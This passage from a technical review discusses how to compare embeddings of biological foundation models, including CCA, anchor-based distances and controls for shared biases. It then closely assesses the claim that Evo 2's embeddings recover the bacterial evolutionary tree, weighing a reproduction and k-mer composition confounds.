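Two such models with equal outputs have a CCA of 1, though their CKA can be lower. A CCA of 1 is not guaranteed if the outputs are only nearly equal. Suppose a model places eight kinds of object at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with cats next to dogs and opposite trucks. Each label's vector points in the same direction as its objects but has length 50. Given a cat, the model assigns almost all the probability to "cat" and about 4 in 10 million to "dog". A second model uses the same circle but puts dogs opposite cats. It gives the correct label the same probability as the first model does, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs is below 0.0001.

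The two models' embeddings differ completely in how similar they make cats and dogs. No linear map can turn one arrangement into the other, because a linear map keeps opposite points opposite. The difference shows only in the probabilities of wrong answers. For a cat, the logarithm of the probability of "dog" is about −15 in the first model and −100 in the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence weights each label by its probability, so this gap barely affects it.

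*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* therefore proposes a distance based on how these logarithms vary across inputs and labels. If the distance between two models is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their embeddings is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of embedding dimensions. The guarantee weakens as M grows, so at 768 dimensions ε would have to be very small for the bound to be useful.

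The problem also arises in ordinary training, where some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 performed similarly well but had substantially different embeddings. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer in the new distance and had more similar embeddings. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that embeddings in existing pretrained models were nearly identifiable, and that independent component analysis resolved the remaining linear ambiguity. Equal accuracy is still weak evidence that two protein models have the same geometry, so it is worth also comparing their log-probabilities for unlikely amino acids.

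### Comparing models by distances to landmarks

Describing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of inputs, called *anchors*, also avoids matching coordinates. With 300 anchor proteins, every other protein becomes a list of 300 similarities, and the lists from two models can be compared directly. Maiorca describes the original method, which measures similarity by cosine. It works if the models differ by a rotation or a change of scale, but stretching some directions more than others changes the cosines.

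Yu and colleagues replace the cosines with distances measured through a decoder. These *relative geodesic representations* should stay the same under any change of coordinates that the decoder undoes. Their shortcut of decoding straight lines also has this property if the two latent spaces differ only by an invertible linear map, because such a map keeps straight lines straight. In their tests, the method outperformed earlier ones at finding the same input in another model's embeddings and at connecting one model's encoder to another's decoder.

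Models such as image classifiers have no decoder that reconstructs the input, so Yu and colleagues train a small network on top of the embedding and measure distances in its outputs. With this addition, the method applies to more models. One version of the small network predicts class labels, and two models may then agree partly because their small networks learned the same labels. A scientist who wants to know whether two cell models arrange cells similarly should therefore not train these networks to predict the cell types in question.

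### Where the agreement comes from

It is tempting to argue that whatever two separately trained networks have in common must come from the data. How far this works depends on how the networks differ:

| The models differ in | Agreement makes this unlikely | Agreement could still come from |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | An accident of the starting weights | The training data, their preparation, the architecture or the training objective |
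| Architecture | A quirk of one design | The training data and their preparation |
| Training data | A quirk of one collection | Overlap between the collections, or a shared architecture |
| Type of input, such as protein sequence or structure | A quirk of one data format | The same choice of proteins in both formats |

Published models often differ less than their names suggest. The ESM2, ESMC, ESM3 and ProstT5 models in Edamadaka and colleagues' list were all trained on the same protein collection, UniRef50. If that collection over-represents some organisms, all of these models may exaggerate the same differences. ESM3 and ProstT5 also appear twice each, once as a sequence model and once as a structure model, and agreement within either pair is weak evidence that independently trained models would agree.

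Even models with no training data in common can have the same biases. Networks tend to give simple features more of the variance, so two protein models might agree mainly because both separate long proteins from short ones. A partial correlation can test this. Suppose the distances in two models have a correlation of 0.6, and both have a correlation of 0.7 with the difference in length. The correlation that remains after allowing for length is

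(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.22,

so most of the agreement was about length. The raw inputs and an untrained network are useful controls here too, as they are for probes.

Agreement that remains after all these checks is good evidence that the geometry reflects something in the data, but it doesn't show that the embedding matches the variables that generated the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) makes this distinction, noting that results like those of Roeder and colleagues only relate learned embeddings to each other. Linking an embedding to the true variables takes further assumptions about how the data arose, which biologists can rarely check.

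Disagreement between models also needs interpretation. In Edamadaka and colleagues' study, MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules very well, but its embeddings were unlike those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and a more accurate model did outperform it on a broader test. But MACE-OFF was also trained on a different dataset from the materials models it was compared with, so its unusual geometry doesn't by itself show that it is wrong.

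## A case judged step by step: evolutionary distance in a DNA model

In August 2025, Pearce and colleagues at Goodfire reported in *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* that distances between bacterial species in the embeddings of Evo 2, a DNA model, follow their distances on the evolutionary tree. This claim is a good one to check carefully because biologists already have a tree to compare the embeddings with, a small team has tried to reproduce the result, and other researchers have since tested what Evo 2's embeddings contain.

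### The model and the tree

Evo 2 reads DNA one letter at a time and predicts the next letter. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained it on 9.3 trillion letters, in versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) lists Goodfire as a collaborator on the project, so an outside check is especially welcome.

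The tree comes from the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB), which covers about 107,000 bacterial species. The length of a branch reflects how many mutations separate its two ends, and the evolutionary distance between two species is the total length of the branches that join them. GTDB's researchers infer the tree by comparing 120 proteins that most bacteria share, so these distances are themselves a measure of sequence similarity, though a carefully modelled one.

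### From genomes to three correlations

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes a reproduction that took 4.5 days on one graphics processor. It followed Goodfire's procedure as closely as it could:

1. Sample regions of 4,000 letters that together cover about 5% of a species' genome.
2. Run each region through Evo 2 and average the embeddings of its last 2,000 letters at layer 24 of 32. The first 2,000 letters serve only as context.
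3. Average over the regions, which gives one list of 4,096 numbers per species.
4. Compute the cosine distance between every two species.
5. Link each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measure the shortest path through the resulting graph.
6. Train a linear projection from 4,096 numbers to 10, so that the angles between projected species match their distances on the tree.

The last step is metric learning with the tree as teacher. Goodfire used more than 2,400 bacterial species and the reproduction used 2,458. Their correlations with evolutionary distance were:

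| Distance between species | Correlation | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Spearman | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through the graph | Pearson | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle after the learned projection | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.504 |

A Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the distances, while a Pearson correlation also depends on how closely they follow a straight line. Goodfire's 0.80 and 0.78 are therefore not comparable, so they are not evidence that paths through the graph order species better than plain cosines do. To show that the curved shape helps, one would need the same coefficient for both distances.

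### Why the reproduction came out weaker

The reproduction calls its result a qualitative success because all three correlations are positive and several bacterial classes form separate clusters. But a correlation of 0.379 accounts for 14% of the variance in evolutionary distance, compared with 61% for Goodfire's 0.78.

One explanation they offer is the choice of species. They took theirs from three files of Evo 2's training data, whereas Goodfire may have sampled the tree more evenly. This matters because a correlation depends on how widely the distances vary. Suppose the distance in an embedding equals the evolutionary distance plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is then 0.80 if the evolutionary distances have a standard deviation of 0.67, but 0.37 if their standard deviation is 0.2. It falls to 0.105 only if their standard deviation is about 0.05. The species in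 the reproduction were spread more widely than that, so the choice of species probably doesn't explain the cosine result by itself.

They also suspect the graph, because 27 links per species may connect the wrong species in sparsely sampled parts of the tree. An earlier run on fewer species gave a slightly cleaner plot. But the cosine distances show the widest gap, and they don't use the graph.

The two teams also scored the projection differently. Goodfire held out about 20% of the species at a time, by clade (an ancestor and all its descendants), and tested the projection on those. The reproduction used the same species for training and testing, which normally raises a score, so this difference makes the gap harder to explain. Goodfire's held-out score is more informative, because a projection from 4,096 dimensions can fit 2,458 training species perfectly even if their embeddings are random.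 Since a perfect fit was possible, the reproduction's score of only 0.504 suggests that its training stopped well short of the best fit.

The researchers who reproduced the work were unsure of several of Goodfire's settings, including which species it used, how long it trained the projection and how it decided that the graph was well connected. Goodfire chose layer 24 because probes for taxonomic groups worked best there. This could make the correlations slightly too high, unless the layer was chosen and tested on different species.

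Another cause may be that the reproduction sampled too little DNA. It reports five samples per genome and 5% coverage, but five regions of 4,000 letters make up 5% of a genome only if it has 400,000 letters, and most bacterial genomes have millions. If each sample is one region, each species average came from far less DNA than the procedure requires, and the extra noise would weaken all three correlations.

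The reproduction is thus evidence that an evolutionary signal exists, but not that it is as strong as reported. The reproduction's result is also too uncertain to be strong evidence against Goodfire's figures.

### Three million pairs, but few independent ones

The 2,458 species form about 3 million pairs, but the pairs overlap and related species share most of their history, so any correlation is less secure than the number of pairs suggests. Felsenstein warned biologists in 1985 against treating related species as independent data points, and Arcadia Science (2025) compares large biological models with the comparative studies he discussed.

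A single ancient split can produce a high correlation. Suppose half of the species lie on each side of it, and evolutionary distances average 1 within a side and 2 across the split, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both cases. Distances in an embedding that only separated the two sides would have a correlation of 0.86 with evolutionary distance. It is therefore worth computing the correlation within each bacterial class as well.

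Evo 2 may also have learned about the tree directly from labels in its training data. According to the reproduction, the data for a later stage of training contain taxonomic labels, such as the domain and phylum, written into the DNA every 131,000 letters. The sequences embedded for the reproduction didn't include the labels, but the model could already have learned from them. How much this matters depends on whether the model was trained to predict the labels or only given them as input. Until someone repeats the analysis on a version saved before this stage, we can't assume that Evo 2 learned the tree from unlabelled DNA.

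### Short words can carry the same signal

A simpler explanation is that closely related bacteria have similar DNA, so any embedding that gives similar sequences similar numbers will put them near one another, even if it encodes nothing about ancestry. Goodfire guarded against this by averaging each species' embeddings over regions of its genome. Regions from different places in two genomes seldom contain the same genes, so the distance between two species' averages can't be a simple count of mismatched letters.

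However, averaging preserves composition. The share of letters that are G or C, called the GC content, varies widely among bacteria and tends to be similar in relatives. The frequencies of *k-mers*, words of k letters, describe composition in more detail. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible 6-mers, for example.

Suppose the embedding at each position depended only on the last six letters. If e(w) is the embedding after the word w, and f(w) is the frequency of that word in the genome, the species average is

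Σ f(w) e(w),

summed over all 4,096 words. This is a linear function of the 6-mer frequencies. A model that used only six letters of context would therefore still place species with similar 6-mer frequencies close together, and these would often be relatives.

*Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) describes an extreme case in a different network. Near the start of training, the embedding at each position represented little more than the letter there, so averaging over more than 1,000 positions left only the base composition. Because the species had almost the same composition, their averages were nearly identical. The researchers replaced the average with a position-by-position measure of similarity between two species.

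### How much of Evo 2's embedding is composition?

*The Geometric Alignment Tax* (Raju, 2026) tested this with the two strands of DNA. Either strand can be derived from the other by reversing the order of the letters and swapping A with T and C with G. Raju measured the distances between DNA sequences in the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2, measured them again for the opposite strands, and correlated the two sets. The correlation was about 0.88 for real human DNA but about 0.14 for random sequences.

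Raju then shuffled each real sequence while keeping its counts of adjacent letter pairs. The shuffled sequences recovered 97% of the difference between random and real DNA, while artificial sequences that matched only the collection's average pair frequencies recovered 3%. Raju concludes that Evo 2's embeddings work as k-mer histograms. The test is good evidence that each sequence's own composition dominates these distances, at least in human DNA, but other information could still be present.

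Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, compared five DNA models with plain 6-mer frequencies. They trained the same type of classifier on each for 57 tasks, such as recognising where genes start or where cells cut and rejoin RNA. They also tested whether adding a model's embedding to the 6-mer frequencies helped, and how well a linear map could predict the embedding from those frequencies:

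| Model | Tasks where 6-mers beat the embedding | Tasks where adding the embedding to 6-mers helped | Median R² of the embedding predicted from 6-mers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 13 | 46 | 0.51 |
| Caduceus | 26 | 35 | 0.71 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 | 18 | 0.75 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 | 18 | 0.19 |
| Evo 2, 1 billion parameters | 52 | 8 | 0.17 |

These results make 6-mer counts a necessary baseline, and NTv3 shows that a model can beat it. The results don't settle Goodfire's claim, because Civale and colleagues used a smaller version of Evo 2, took embeddings from its final layer, and didn't include a task about evolutionary distance.

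The R² of 0.17 seems to contradict Raju's description of a k-mer histogram. The model size, the layer, the sequences or the way the R² is calculated could explain this. The R² is an average that weights every coordinate of the embedding equally, while a distance depends mostly on the coordinates that vary most. Suppose 6-mers explain 95% of one coordinate with a variance of 100, and 10% of each of 99 coordinates with a variance of 0.1. The average R² is 0.11, yet 6-mers explain 87% of the total variance. Averaging over a genome may further strengthen the influence of composition, because effects of letter order that differ between regions partly cancel.

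*Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome* (Wu, 2026) reports a strong linear correspondence between the embeddings of Evo 2 and those of GenomeOcean, a separately trained model of DNA from environmental samples. This makes it less likely that Evo 2's geometry is an accident of one training run. But a linear correspondence can stretch distances, and composition could also explain some of the agreement, since both models could have learned the same word frequencies.

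### The missing control

None of the three correlations with evolutionary distance allows for composition. A partial correlation would do so, as it does for protein length. Suppose, with invented figures, that embedding distance and evolutionary distance correlate at 0.78, and that each correlates at 0.85 with the distance between k-mer frequencies. The correlation that remains is

(0.78 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.21.

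The answer depends heavily on the k-mer correlation, which is why someone has to measure it:

| Correlation of each distance with k-mer distance (invented) | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.85 | 0.21 |
| 0.88 | 0.02 |

If the remaining correlation were near zero, the original 0.78 would still be true, but biologists could get the same information by counting k-mers, without Evo 2. Mutations change k-mer frequencies, so composition partly reflects evolution. The formula removes only linear relationships with k-mer distance, so some of the remaining correlation could still come from composition.

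Goodfire's projection needs a different baseline because it was trained using the tree. The fair comparison is to train the same kind of projection on the 4,096 6-mer frequencies and test it on the same held-out clades. If that projection also reached 0.98, we would learn little about Evo 2 from Goodfire's result. One could also shuffle each bacterial region while keeping its 6-mer counts, recompute the species averages, and see how far the correlations fall. Civale and colleagues ran such shuffles for other models but report none for Evo 2.

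### Matching distances without recovering the tree

Biologists use a tree mainly for its branching order, which a correlation between distances can miss. Suppose species A and B are each other's closest relatives, and so are C and D. Each species is at distance 1 from the point where it splits from its closest relative, and a branch of length 0.05 joins the two splits. We can then identify the right pairs only from the small difference between the sum of the distances A–B and C–D, which is 4, and the sum of A–C and B–D, which is 4.1.

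A Pearson correlation of 0.98 leaves a typical error of about 20% of the distances' standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.5, the typical error is 0.1, which is enough to reverse the order of two distances such as 4 and 4.1. An embedding could therefore match evolutionary distances closely overall and still give the wrong tree where branches are short. Building a tree from the embedding and comparing it with the accepted one would test this directly.

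*Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* introduces a benchmark of this kind for protein models. Existing models consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees, although they did well at predicting hidden amino acids and which parts of a protein touch. The paper also presents Phyla, a model that reads several sequences together and learns directly from about 3,000 trees. Phyla beat the next-best model by 13% at rebuilding trees and by 10% at grouping sequences by taxonomy.

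These failures show that predicting sequences well isn't enough evidence that a model has learned the tree. They don't refute Goodfire's result, though, since a species average combines many genes and the benchmark tests protein models.

### Does training on letters distort the geometry?

Raju claims more broadly that models trained to predict discrete tokens distort the continuous structure of whatever they describe. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, treats the possible answers as unrelated categories. If the right answer is bin 100, putting all the remaining probability on bin 101 gives the same loss as putting it on bin 200. With a squared-error loss, an answer of 200 would give a loss ten thousand times as large as an answer of 101.

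To test this, Raju trained three small networks on simulated physical systems, with each measurement rounded into one of 256 bins. One version of each network predicted the next bin as a category, while the other had the same encoder but predicted a number. Raju then altered 1% of the positions in each sequence and measured how much the arrangement of the embeddings changed, after allowing for rotation.

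On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, the numerical output reduced this distortion from 0.072 to 0.0085 in a network that mixes convolutions and attention. Raju highlights this 8.5-fold improvement, which is the best case. For a small transformer, the distortion fell from 0.096 to 0.034, or 2.8-fold. Both versions still received binned inputs, so the experiment tests the effect of the output and its loss, not of turning data into tokens.

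Raju also replaced the equal bins with codes learned from the data. Distortion rose from 0.073 with 64 codes to 0.105 with 1,024, even though more codes described the data more accurately. Raju explains that a small change is more likely to cross a boundary when the boundaries are closer together. But Raju also fits a law in which distortion falls as the number of codes grows, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

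Extending the argument from physics to DNA is a weaker step. Physical measurements lie on a number line, but A, C, G and T are categories, so there is no obvious numerical output to use. Raju accepts that the controlled tests cover only simulated physics. For DNA, Raju changed the human gene BRCA1 one letter at a time and found that the embedding moved about 3,000 times as far in DNABERT-2 as in Evo 2. In a test on simulated oscillators, the three small networks differed by a factor of only 1.3.

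The four DNA models differ in size, training data and design, and Raju doesn't present the comparison as a controlled test. The units also exaggerate the contrast, because the physics test measured straight-line movement while the DNA test used cosine distance, which grows with the square of the angle when angles are small. A 3,000-fold difference in cosine distance is therefore only about a 55-fold difference in angle.

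The BRCA1 test measures sensitivity to a single changed letter, while Goodfire's claim is about how Evo 2 arranges bacteria. Evo 2 could have very little of that sensitivity and still arrange bacteria by ancestry, because two species differ at a great many positions. Raju's results are a reason to check the geometry of a DNA model, but they don't show that Goodfire's correlations are wrong.

### How much of the claim stands

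In May 2026, Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* restated the finding as "the entire tree of life lies on a complex manifold". The correlations cover about 2% of the bacterial species in GTDB, and no plants, animals or fungi. Narrower versions of the claim have different levels of support:

| Claim about Evo 2 | Standing |
|---|---|
| Distances between species averages carry some information about bacterial ancestry | Well supported, since both teams found it |
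| A linear projection recovers evolutionary distance almost perfectly in new clades | Goodfire reports it, but the reproduction fell far short and held out no clades |
| Distances along a curved manifold match the tree better than cosines do | Open, because the published coefficients differ in type |
| The embeddings hold evolutionary information that k-mer frequencies lack | Open |
| One can rebuild the correct tree from the embeddings | Open, since a correlation of distances doesn't test it |
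| Evo 2 uses these distances to predict DNA | Open, since it would take an intervention on the embeddings |

The question about k-mer frequencies is the easiest to answer. Counting k-mers in 2,458 genomes doesn't require a graphics processor, and the researchers who ran the reproduction have saved their embeddings and offer to share them.
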